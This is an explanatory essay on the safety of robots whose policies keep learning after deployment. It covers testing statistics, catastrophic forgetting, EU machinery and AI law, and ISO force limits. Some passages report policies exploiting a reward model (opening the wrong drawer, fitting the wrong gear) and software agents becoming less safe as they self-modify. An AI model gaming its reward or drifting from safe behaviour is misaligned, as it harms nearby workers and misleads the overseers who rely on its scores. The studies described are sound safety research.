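Some mistakes trigger neither a request for help nor an alarm, because the robot can't distinguish a dangerous situation from a safe one. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, gives the example of a driverless car that can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it drives on with high confidence when it should pull over.

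*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for predicting a robot's blind spots. A situation, as the robot perceives it, is a blind spot if the robot's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. An overseer corrects the robot or demonstrates the task, which gives each perceived situation a mixture of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. The method estimates how unreliable these labels are rather than taking a majority vote, which would call a situation safe if nine out of ten labels were "acceptable". It then trains a model to predict blind spots in situations that nobody has labelled.

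Researchers tested the blind-spot model in two video games with a simulated overseer. In one, based on Flappy Bird, an agent that never asked for help scored about −317 and one that always asked scored about 13. Most agents that used the blind-spot model asked for help at 14% to 25% of steps and scored between −198 and −125, so they avoided many mistakes but remained far from safe. One version, which had learned from demonstrations that never came close to the danger, asked at only 5% of steps and scored −373, worse than never asking.

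The method assumes that the robot's blind spots correlate with something it can perceive. For example, an arm without a camera on the worker can't see that she is about to reach into the tray, but it might learn that corrections tend to come when the tray is nearly empty, and ask before swinging over it.

### What a decisive test would measure

The question is how often a supervisor stops the robot soon enough, that is, how often

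$$t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where all three times count from the start of the mistake or, for stopping, from her reaction. Common detection scores don't answer this. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any time from its onset, however late. Its real-robot tests include ten failures of each type. Catching all ten would still be compatible with missing up to 26% of such failures.

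A better test would plant mistakes in a working arm, with a dummy hand in the tray and supervisors who don't know when the mistakes will happen. It would run for full shifts, with one robot and with several, with and without an alarm, and would count false alarms too. The mistakes would have to come at different rates, since people who see one every ten minutes are likely to stay more alert than people who see one a week. The engineers would also need to repeat the test after the policy changed, because the supervisor would be used to the old policy and the detector would be tuned to it.

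Supervisors would have to catch about 300 mistakes in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. Testing them with one planted mistake per shift would take about 300 shifts, so a factory with three robot arms would probably need to pool its results with other factories.

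## Does a tested robot stay safe after it learns?

Since a supervisor will miss some mistakes, the factory also needs evidence that the arm rarely makes dangerous ones, which it usually gets by testing the arm before putting it to work. But a test covers only $\pi_k$, the policy the arm ran at the time, and the next update replaces it with an untested $\pi_{k+1}$. Supporters of fixed releases and supporters of continuous learning disagree about how far the old result applies to the new policy.

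### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a policy causes harm in a share $p$ of its attempts, and attempts don't affect each other. The chance of $n$ harmless attempts in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest harm rate that such a run leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last column of the table assumes four minutes per attempt, about as long as AgiBot's robots take to brew tea or make juice.

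| Harmless attempts in a row | Harm rate still possible | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,000 hours |

If one attempt does cause harm, the engineers need about 4,700 attempts instead of 3,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

A fleet of 16 robots would need 12.5 hours to complete 3,000 four-minute attempts with a single policy. In Learning While Deploying, Wang and colleagues trained a fleet of that size for four hours in total and sent it a new policy every 50 training steps. That is roughly 60 robot-hours, enough for 900 four-minute attempts. Even if all 900 had been harmless, this would show only that the average harm rate across all versions of the policy was below about 0.33%. A dangerous version that ran for ten minutes could easily go unnoticed in that average.

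Frequent short tests also give bad policies more chances to pass. A policy that causes harm once in 20 attempts has a 19% chance of completing 32 attempts without harm. If engineers test ten such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

### How much of the old test carries over

An update usually leaves most of the robot's behaviour alone, so the old test may still be worth something. If the new policy would do exactly what the old one did in all but a share $\delta$ of attempts, then

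$$p_{k+1} \leq p_k + \delta.$$

This is the worst case, in which every changed attempt causes harm. A robot that chooses a movement once a second makes 240 choices in a four-minute attempt. If an update changes each choice with a probability of only 0.001, about 21% of attempts will include at least one changed movement. Keeping $\delta$ below 0.001 would require that probability to be at most about four in a million, and a robot that changed so little would hardly learn anything.

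The old test alone therefore can't support a strict claim about the new policy. The engineers also need to examine how the robot behaves in the changed attempts, which a count of completed tasks doesn't measure. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots against eight kinds of limit, such as pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or tilting a carried object by more than 15°. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of the LIBERO tabletop tasks, yet each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of its attempts. These figures overstate the danger, since moving an object slightly more than 5 mm is hardly an accident, but they do show that a high success rate is weak evidence of safety.

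Fine-tuning can make a robot safer or less safe. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks and had a program check every step against them. They then fine-tuned several VLAs on demonstrations that broke none of the rules. The share of attempts that broke a rule fell from 22.3% to 17.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but rose from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA, a smaller model.

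The models probably looked safe before fine-tuning because they often did nothing. $\pi_{0.5}$ touched a task object in only 41% of attempts at first and in 84% afterwards. When it did touch something, the violation rate fell from 54% to 21%. A robot can therefore do well on a safety test because it is incompetent, and do worse once it learns its job.

### Forgetting

A neural network that trains on a new task can forget how to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on real robots by training $\pi_{0.5}$ on five single-arm tasks, one after another, and then testing it on all five, with partial credit for each completed step. Five separate policies, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9 out of 100, while the policy trained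 on the tasks in sequence averaged 31.4. That policy scored 20 on stacking bowls, the first task it learned, 0 on hanging up a cup, the second, and 85 on pushing a box, the last. On five two-armed tasks, the policy trained in sequence averaged 38.3 and the separate policies averaged 88.0.

As a remedy, they tested experience replay, which mixes stored recordings of old tasks into the new training. With replay, the average rose to 97.2 on both sets of tasks. But the result depended on the settings. The standard set-up took a fifth of its training batches from old tasks. When the team cut this to a twentieth, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21.1 points. When they raised it to half, the robot kept its old skills but had more trouble learning new ones. Even the standard setting failed when one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, because learning with one arm damaged the two-armed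 skills.

Simulated studies are more encouraging. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that one VLA with replay lost less than 3 percentage points on average on earlier LIBERO tasks. Without replay, two VLAs lost about 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks, though brief retraining could restore the lost skills. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without replay, using RL on the robot's latest attempts to train small add-on matrices while the original parameters stayed frozen. Average forgetting was 1 percentage point or less on three sets of LIBERO tasks.

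Zhu and colleagues suspect that such simulations understate forgetting, because the test tasks resemble each other and often appear in a VLA's original training data. The training method may also matter, since Zhu's team used imitation and Hu and colleagues used RL. Trying the RL method on the real-robot tasks would help separate the two explanations.

These experiments measure whether a robot can still do its old tasks, but a robot could keep every skill and still stop slowing down near a person's hand. It could also learn a skill without learning when not to use it. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe tasks with dangerous versions of them. After fine-tuning on safe tasks alone, the VLA $\pi_0$ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. When the training data also included refusals, it completed 4% of the dangerous tasks and still 36% of the safe ones. A robot that learns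 at work mostly records jobs that somebody wanted done, so its data may contain very few refusals.

### Drift between the arm and the worker

The arm can also become more dangerous without any update if the worker changes how she behaves around it. Suppose it swings over the tray once in 200 gears. During the safety test, the worker is wary and has her hand in the tray for only 1% of those swings, so the arm hits her hand about once in 20,000 gears. After three quiet months, she relaxes, and her hand is in the tray for 20% of the swings. The arm now hits her hand once in 1,000 gears, or nearly twice a shift.

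If the arm keeps learning while the worker adapts to it, each change can reinforce the other. When she works around the swing instead of correcting it, training may make the swing more common. If she later becomes less careful, she will be working with a policy trained around a more careful person. Freezing the policy would stop the arm from changing, but her behavior could still change.

Experiments on fine-tuned VLAs do little to help estimate this risk. Fan and colleagues' simulated scenes, for instance, contain no people. The factory could at least record how often hands enter the arm's working area and compare this with the rate during the test. A large increase would justify repeating the test, even if the version number had not changed.

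### Rewards that favour the wrong outcome

A policy can also become less safe while doing what its reward encourages. Some systems use a reward model, a network that watches an attempt and scores it. In a simulated nut-assembly task from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot's score from a vision-language model kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task. An ordinary success test would catch this fault before release.

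In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a fault that is harder to notice. They told a robot to open the middle drawer and trained its policy on scores from Robometer, an existing reward model. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row of this table.

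| Training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond demonstrations | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's scores on redrawn images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-drawer gap between training on Robometer's scores and training on the simulator's record was 14.2 points, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 25. The size of the effect could differ on a factory robot, because overall success rates were low and the policies were small ones built for one task, not VLAs.

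The reason for the effect should still apply, though. Training of this kind follows the same formula as in the fleet example, where the hard push became more common, but with the score of a whole attempt in place of $Q$. Suppose the gearbox arm fits the right gear in 30% of attempts, fits the wrong gear in 10% and jams in 60%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training changes their shares to 53%, 15% and 32%. The wrong gear becomes more common, even though it scores lower than the right one, because it scores much higher than jams.

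Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures had achieved very little. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check that engineers can run before training. They score attempts made by the starting policy and look for failures that score higher than the attempts they would replace. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout but didn't raise it in the other two. They could also repair the reward by redrawing the images so that every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its original place. Redrawing is easiest in a simulator. Engineers also have to think of a failure before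 they can check for it, and few would think of a robot fitting the right gear after swinging over the tray.

### Software agents that change themselves

Evidence from language models suggests that training on harmless data can weaken the caution a model has already learned. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a form of forgetting and finds that adding too many safety examples makes the model refuse harmless requests. Goel (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimates the safety risk throughout training and uses the estimate to restrict the model's updates. This preserved safe behaviour in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with little loss of usefulness. Many VLAs are about this size, but a robot would need a risk estimate for movements instead of text.

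Some software agents also change through their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined four ways this can happen: an agent can retrain its model, accumulate memories, write new tools or reorganise its workflow. They found safety problems with all four, even in agents built on leading models of the time. For example, agents behaved less safely as they accumulated memories, and introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. The finding about memory matters for robots like the one in *VLRLA*, which learns only by remembering earlier attempts.

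### Limiting an update and checking it

Engineers can restrict what an update changes. During their fleet's four hours of work, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions and trained only the part that generates movements, which has about 300 million of the model's roughly 2.7 billion parameters. Freezing the rest helps the robot keep recognising a gear or a hand, but the parameters that control how it moves near the hand can still change.

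Developers can also train robots on safety directly. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train $\pi_{0.5}$ to favour safe attempts over unsafe ones, and the share of safe attempts on one set of LIBERO tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. Replay should include recordings of safe behaviour, refusals and completed jobs. But the right mixture is hard to find. *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that choosing the proportion of robot data to general data takes many training runs and real-world tests.

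Before releasing an updated policy, the factory can run it on its old tasks and compare the results with the previous version's, as Boston Dynamics does with its walking software. Engineers should count broken safety rules separately from failed tasks. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a violation rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, they need about 1,800 attempts with each version. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 18,500.

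A factory can collect some of this evidence by giving the update to a few robots first, which software companies call a canary release. One gearbox arm handles 1,920 gears in a shift, so one shift with each version would be enough to look for the larger change, while the smaller one would take nearly ten shifts with each. The trial limits how many people are exposed to a bad update, but those at the chosen benches still take the risk, and they should know about it. Their benches may also differ from the others. If both trays there are always straight, the trial won't show what the arm does when a tray is askew.

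If the trial goes badly, the engineers can roll back to the previous policy. They then have to remove or relabel the data that caused the fault, or the next round of training may reintroduce it. Robots in a fleet that loads updates between attempts can be running different versions at once, so the log has to record the version used for each attempt. Rolling back doesn't repair physical damage, such as a chipped gear, and the worker may already have adjusted to the newer policy.

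Bharadhwaj (2021) made an early proposal for checks of this sort in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*. Human auditors would watch short stretches of the robot's behaviour and mark each as acceptable or unacceptable. During training, an unacceptable mark would make the system switch to a different reward. Afterwards, the auditors would write a specification sheet for the robot's users, giving the share of acceptable behaviour for each task, such as 0.87 for one and 0.52 for another.

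Bharadhwaj acknowledged that the scheme was impractical as described, because people can't watch a robot for days and would struggle to supply good replacement rewards. The sheet would also be out of date after the first update. Programs like Peng and colleagues' can now do much of the watching in simulation and could check every new version. But they can check only written rules, and on a real bench they would need sensors to measure the positions and forces that a simulator provides automatically.

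### Which safety claims survive an update

A safety claim still holds after an update if it doesn't depend on what the policy does. The 30-newton cap on the arm's pushing force doesn't, because a separate layer enforces it. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a more ambitious layer, a safety filter that protects a robot's whole body from collisions and works with a VLA without retraining it. The filter improved collision avoidance in every case the researchers tried, although it made some tasks harder. It also depends on what the cameras can see. If an update taught the arm to carry a cover in a way that blocked the camera's view of the worker, the unchanged filter could fail.

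Some separate layers are also learned. *VLA-Stem* (2026) keeps the VLA frozen and trains a second policy to follow its planned movements while reacting to obstacles. In the researchers' tests with obstacles, this design had the highest rate of collision-free success, while a single VLA seemed to have trouble combining precise work with reliable safety responses. But the second policy learned from one particular VLA's plans, so engineers will have to test the pair again if the VLA learns to plan differently.

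A learned layer can also have gaps from the start. *HazardArena* tested a vision-language model that checks a frozen policy's actions and can make the robot hold still. In one set-up, the model detected every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property.

| Claim about the gearbox arm | What supports it | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| It never pushes with more than 30 newtons | A force cap outside the policy | Still holds, if the cap and its sensors work |
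| It stops before it reaches a person | A fixed filter and its cameras | Holds if the filter can still see the person and stop the arm in time |
| A learned safety layer catches dangerous movements | Tests with the old policy's movements | Needs a new test |
| It causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 harmless attempts with the old policy | Needs new attempts, unless fixed limits alone guarantee it |
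| It withdraws to the right | The worker's experience | Needs a new check and a warning to the worker |

A safety claim that still holds after the robot learns may cover less than it seems to. For example, a push of 30 newtons may be harmless from a blunt gripper but not from a sharp tool, so the engineer has to reconsider the force limit if the arm learns to use a sharp tool.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

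Supporters of continuous learning are making a claim about their method of updating, so testing one more policy wouldn't settle the matter. A better experiment would test the method. If 59 typical updates in a row left a robot no less safe, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such updates make it less safe.

At 1,800 attempts per version, testing the starting policy and its 59 successors would take 108,000 attempts, more than four times as many as Peng and colleagues ran in their whole study. Sixteen robots working around the clock on four-minute tasks would finish in about 19 days. A few updates would look worse by chance and need a second test. That is a lot of testing, but a company with a fleet of robots could do it.

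The experiment should compare three groups of robots: one that receives every update immediately, one that receives only updates that have passed a release check, and one that never changes. Engineers would count completed tasks, measure forces and distances, and place dummy hands where people reach. They would repeat the tests after several months of normal work, moving the dummy hands to match the workers' new habits. If the first group broke no more safety rules than the second, the release check would add little except delay. If it broke clearly more, the case for checking each version before release would be much stronger.

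No experiment of this size could settle claims about rare, severe injuries. To show that they occur in fewer than one in a million attempts, engineers would need about three million harmless attempts with each version of the policy. To prevent those injuries, a robot that updates often has to rely on limits that don't depend on the policy.

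## What machinery law and safety standards allow

Machinery law has relied on limits outside the machine's program since long before robots could learn. On 25 January 1979, a Ford factory in Michigan sent Robert Williams, aged 25, to fetch parts by hand because its automated parts store was malfunctioning. He climbed to the third level of the storage rack, where the arm of a still-running one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* reports that half an hour passed before anyone found his body. The factory had a tagging procedure to protect people working around the machines, but nobody had taught it to Williams.

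A fence protects people from such a machine even if the machine can't sense them. Engineers work out how far the arm can reach, put a barrier beyond that, and wire the gate so that opening it cuts the power. A fixed program keeps the safety assessment valid because the arm repeats the movements that the inspector watched. Fences fail when people bypass them. In 1981, a robot in Japan killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its fence instead of opening the gate.

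The gearbox arm has no fence, and its policy changes. A law that allows it has to specify what else must stay fixed.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation holds fixed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines that companies sell and machines a factory builds for its own use. It excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably exempts some robots in the experiments described so far.

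The Machinery Regulation's preamble describes machines that do defined tasks in structured surroundings and can still learn new actions there. Annex III, section 1.2.1, sets conditions for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic".

The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. In practice, the manufacturer sets these limits, because its risk assessment has to define them. If the manufacturer defines the arm's task as "fit gears of 20 to 60 mm onto shafts", the new gear is probably covered, but it isn't if the definition names one part number. A broader definition lets the arm learn more but gives the manufacturer more hazards to assess.

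The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and the regulation explicitly includes the learning phase. The arm can therefore learn a new way to press, but not to raise its 30-newton cap if a harder push could hurt someone.

A machine with a software-based safety system must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. A fleet that updated this software once a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would accumulate 600,000 versions in five years, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep fast-changing policies out of safety functions.

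Finally, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The regulation doesn't specify a method or a time limit. Having a supervisor take over or returning to an earlier policy might count, but a takeover two seconds too late would not keep a worker safe.

Annex III also lists "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" among its ergonomic principles. This makes it harder to defend a system like Sirius, which depends on a person watching the robot all day. The regulation doesn't ban such work, but it requires manufacturers to reduce strain as far as possible.

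### When an outsider has to assess the robot

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. But the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. A safety function serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and could increase that risk if it failed.

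If the manufacturer relies on the arm's learned policy to protect the worker by slowing down near hands, that policy performs a safety function, and a notified body has to assess the system. If a fixed filter and a force cap protect the worker instead, learning in the policy alone doesn't trigger this requirement. The law therefore favours learning inside enforced limits over the other approaches.

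A manufacturer can choose an outside assessment of a representative machine, of each individual machine, or of the company's full quality assurance system. The last probably best suits a safety function that keeps learning, because it covers how the company produces and checks its updates as well as the first version.

It isn't entirely clear which systems count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, complains that the regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term and that it covers much more than many technologists would assume. The preamble excludes software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. But a hand detector might be trained on thousands of images in the laboratory and then no longer learn once it is on the robot, even though nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. The wording doesn't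 settle whether a manufacturer that releases fixed versions of such a detector needs an outside assessment.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals more directly with systems that continue to learn after sale. Developers of high-risk systems of this kind must reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. This happens at the gearbox bench if the arm trains on recordings of a worker who has got used to avoiding its swing.

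A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system don't count if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might document that a robot arm can change its approach angle by up to 10 degrees and explain how it checks the results. A learned change of 6 degrees would then need no new assessment, provided the arm performed as documented.

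These rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery into a group of products covered mostly by their own safety laws. It also postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

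The Commission must add AI rules to the Machinery Regulation to replace the AI Act's direct requirements, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect a list of AI Act requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and incident reporting. The list includes the article on learning loops but not the one on changes fixed in advance. Unless the Commission goes beyond the list, manufacturers will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own rule about changes they foresaw.

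The additions may also not apply to most robot policies. They cover AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which for products depends on whether the product needs outside assessment. In machinery, that seems to mean mainly learned safety functions, so an ordinary policy behind a fixed filter may face no new requirements.

### ISO standards and US workplace rules

Engineers need something more specific than "safe" or "hazardous", and they usually take their figures from standards. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, updated in 2025. According to Hackaday, the first part is for robot manufacturers and the second covers complete installations. An arm could meet the first part and still be dangerous on the gearbox bench because of its gripper or the position of the tray.

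ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, added force and pressure limits for contact between robots and people that vary by body part. For a hand trapped against a surface, the force limit is 140 newtons, and the pressure limit on the back of the hand is about 200 newtons per square centimetre. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated ISO/TS 15066's material on shared work.

The arm's 30-newton cap is well below the force limit. If the arm pushes with a flat pad of 1 square centimetre, the pressure is 30 newtons per square centimetre. But if it learns a new grip that puts the corner of a gear tooth in front, the same push might act on only 0.1 square centimetres, producing 300 newtons per square centimetre. That is well above the pressure limit, even though the arm never exceeded its force cap.

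The limits apply to the contact itself, whether the robot learned the push or was programmed to make it. But ISO 10218 seems to have no separate procedure for deciding when a policy has changed enough to need reassessment. Installers still have to assess the application and its hazards, and a learning robot can change both after the installers have left.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, including those on machine guards and on cutting the power before maintenance. Employers must also remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. A factory wouldn't need the agency's approval before letting the gearbox arm learn, but it could be penalised for ignoring a known danger. The American industry standard for robots adopts ISO 10218, so it is no clearer about learning.

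A humanoid robot that has to balance may fall on someone when its power goes off. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots of this kind.

### Which learned changes the gearbox arm could make

Suppose the manufacturer has declared gear fitting to be the arm's task, set a movement space, and foreseen in its risk assessment that the policy will keep learning. A fixed filter and the 30-newton cap protect the worker. The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply yet, so no court has ruled on cases like these, but its text suggests the following answers.

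| What the arm learns | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| A better angle for the new gear | No new assessment, if the change stays within the foreseen limits |
| To swing over the tray | Inside the limits if the movement space includes the tray and the risk assessment covers the swing |
| To grip the gear with a tooth leading | The manufacturer has to check the contact pressure again, unless it already covered this grip |
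| To push with more than 30 newtons | The cap has to prevent it |
| To fit covers as well as gears | Outside the defined task, unless the manufacturer included covers |
| To use a sharp tool | Outside the limits; a factory that adds the tool may need a full new assessment |
| To detect hands better, using a learned detector that stops the arm | A notified body has to assess the detector |

If the manufacturer knew about the worker's habit, it could keep the robot out of the space above the tray whenever she is at the bench. The control system would then have to block the swing, however useful it was to the policy.

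The regulation requires a full new assessment when a change is a substantial modification, a term it defines differently from the AI Act. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. If the factory gave the arm a sharp tool and had to add a guard connected to the safety controls, it would probably have to carry out the new assessment.

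### When the robot loses permission to act

A factory may need to stop the arm even though it is working properly. For example, after a bad report from another bench, engineers might withdraw version 13 while this arm is pressing a gear onto a shaft. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn authorisation from a fault or hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. Stopping partway can create a new risk, such as a jammed gear or a trapped finger.

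Gill-Lakhowal recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for such cases. If the arm is holding a gear in the air, it might move to a clear spot and put the gear down. If it is pressing, it might reduce the force to zero, open the gripper and back away. Version 13 has just lost its permission to act, so a fixed exit routine or an earlier approved policy must control these movements instead.

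Some factories can use procedures they already have, such as PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, or ISA-88, a standard for batch production. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check that these cover every stage of the robot's action. They should then withdraw authorisation at random points and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. If the press takes one second of a 15-second job, about one random test in 15 will interrupt it. The factory would need around 300 tests, or 75 minutes of work, to interrupt the press 20 times.

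The team should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout. Learning While Deploying changes policies only between attempts, so a fleet that works this way could keep running the old policy for several minutes.

The Machinery Regulation deals more with stopping a machine than with permission. Each workstation needs a control that can stop some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards, and stop commands take priority over start commands. A normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors. If the arm needs power while stopped, for example to avoid dropping a gear, its control system must monitor and maintain the stopped state.

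### Do the rules block useful learning?

According to the law firm Freshfields, the exclusion of machinery from the AI Act's high-risk rules was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that applying the AI Act on top of existing safety law would duplicate requirements and hinder innovation. They got much of what they wanted, and EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, expects machine makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

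The remaining rules can still delay an improvement. Suppose the workers switch to dark gloves, and the learned hand detector starts to miss them. A day's images might be enough to fix the detector, but the manufacturer couldn't install the fix unless its assessment already covered such updates. In the meantime, the manufacturer would have to slow the arm or take it out of use. Outside assessment also costs money, and an estimated 98% or so of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble.

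However, the case for outside assessment is strongest for the detector, because a bad update could injure someone before anybody noticed. The complaint is weaker for the policy, because it can learn new angles, grips and timings without assessment by a notified body if fixed layers keep it safe. The rules do restrict robots meant to learn entirely new jobs, because manufacturers can't easily assess the hazards of a job that nobody has specified.

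### What the rules miss

The definition of a substantial modification leaves a gap. Suppose an update the manufacturer did not foresee makes the arm swing over the tray once in 20 gears instead of once in 200. The risk has increased, but the change doesn't seem to meet the definition because engineers can fix it by retraining, without new guards. The manufacturer still has to correct a machine that no longer meets the safety requirements, and authorities can demand action even on a compliant machine if it presents a risk, but both depend on someone noticing the change.

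The record-keeping rules might not help with this, because the one-year and five-year periods apply to safety systems and safety software and so may not cover the policy that produced the swing. Another provision requires the machine to collect evidence of software modifications but sets no period for keeping it. The data kept under the one-year and five-year rules is only for showing compliance when a national authority asks for it, and those rules give an injured worker no right to see it.

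The rules protect predictability less than physical safety. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines, "where relevant", to communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. For example, a light on a robot arm could show which way it is about to pull back. But the requirement covers what the machine will do and why, so a manufacturer might meet it without warning the worker that the arm's usual movements had changed overnight.

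It is also unclear who has carried out a modification when a robot changes itself. The manufacturer's server may have trained the new policy, using corrections from the factory's supervisor and recordings from robots at other companies. The regulation places the duties on the "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification, and each of these companies could argue that another one did so.

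## Where robots learn at work today

Responsibility was easier to assign in an early trial at Google, because one corporate group built the robots, trained them and used them in its own offices. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 wheeled robots that learned to sort waste in three office buildings over 24 months. The robots moved items that people had thrown into the wrong bins to the right ones.

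The robots started with simple scripted movements and training in simulation, then improved through reinforcement learning on real attempts. The training data came to 9,527 robot-hours. About 540,000 attempts took place in practice rooms called "robot classrooms" and 32,500 at real waste stations, so less than 6% of them happened on the job. In classroom tests, the final system sorted about 84% of objects correctly. Google also reported that in real use the robots cut misplaced waste by 40% to 50% by weight. A mistake usually just put a bottle in the wrong bin, so the robots could learn in offices with little risk of serious harm.

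Robots have less room for error in factories and warehouses, but some companies think they have to learn there anyway. Wulfmeier, of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, told Fortune (2026) that mastery "has to be earned in real deployments first", because the physical world is full of rare situations. Most information about such deployments comes from the companies selling the robots.

### Practising factory jobs by trial

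The most detailed published account is *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the London company Humanoid. It describes a two-armed robot that started with a vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on demonstrations, then practised three jobs around the clock on real hardware, using reinforcement learning (RL).

| Job | Practice | Output per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 291 rings, then 412 | 60% of picks, then 67% |
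| Handing bottles to a person | 3 days | Up 85% | 80%, then 98% |
| Lifting a tote (a storage box) with both arms | 4 days | 122 totes, then 279 | 77.6%, then 98.9% |

The company is aiming for 99.9%. On the gearbox bench, that would mean about two failures in a shift of 1,920 gears, compared with 21 at 98.9%.

These are Humanoid's own figures, and The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) repeats them without an outside test. But the company made them more believable by having the robot run the original, frozen policy in about 10% of attempts, so that engineers could compare it with the learning policy under the same conditions. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy improved just as much because something in the surroundings had made the job easier. If a factory's workers started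 placing the gears more neatly while the arm was learning, the factory could easily make the mistake of crediting the improvement to the arm's learning.

Two details of the training would matter to anyone standing nearby. Humanoid taught the robot to work faster by speeding up its planned movements, first by a quarter and then by half. In the run it describes, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 after the first increase, then recovered as the robot practiced. A co-worker would have seen the arm speed up overnight and start fumbling. In long runs, joints not used in the task also began to drift, including those in the robot's idle arm, because nothing in the reward kept them still. An extra training term fixed this. A test that counted only delivered rings might not have revealed the drift until it disrupted the work.

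Humanoid writes that collisions and large forces are "routine" in its applications. The robot's arms yield on contact, and a separate monitor stops the robot when the force at the wrist passes a threshold, then reverses its recent movements to pull the arm away. Each stop ends the attempt, so the policy learns to avoid causing one. The company reports that stops became less frequent during training, which is more than most of the fleet studies report about safety. However, it designed these measures to prevent damage to the robot, and it gives no force limit for contact with the person taking the bottle.

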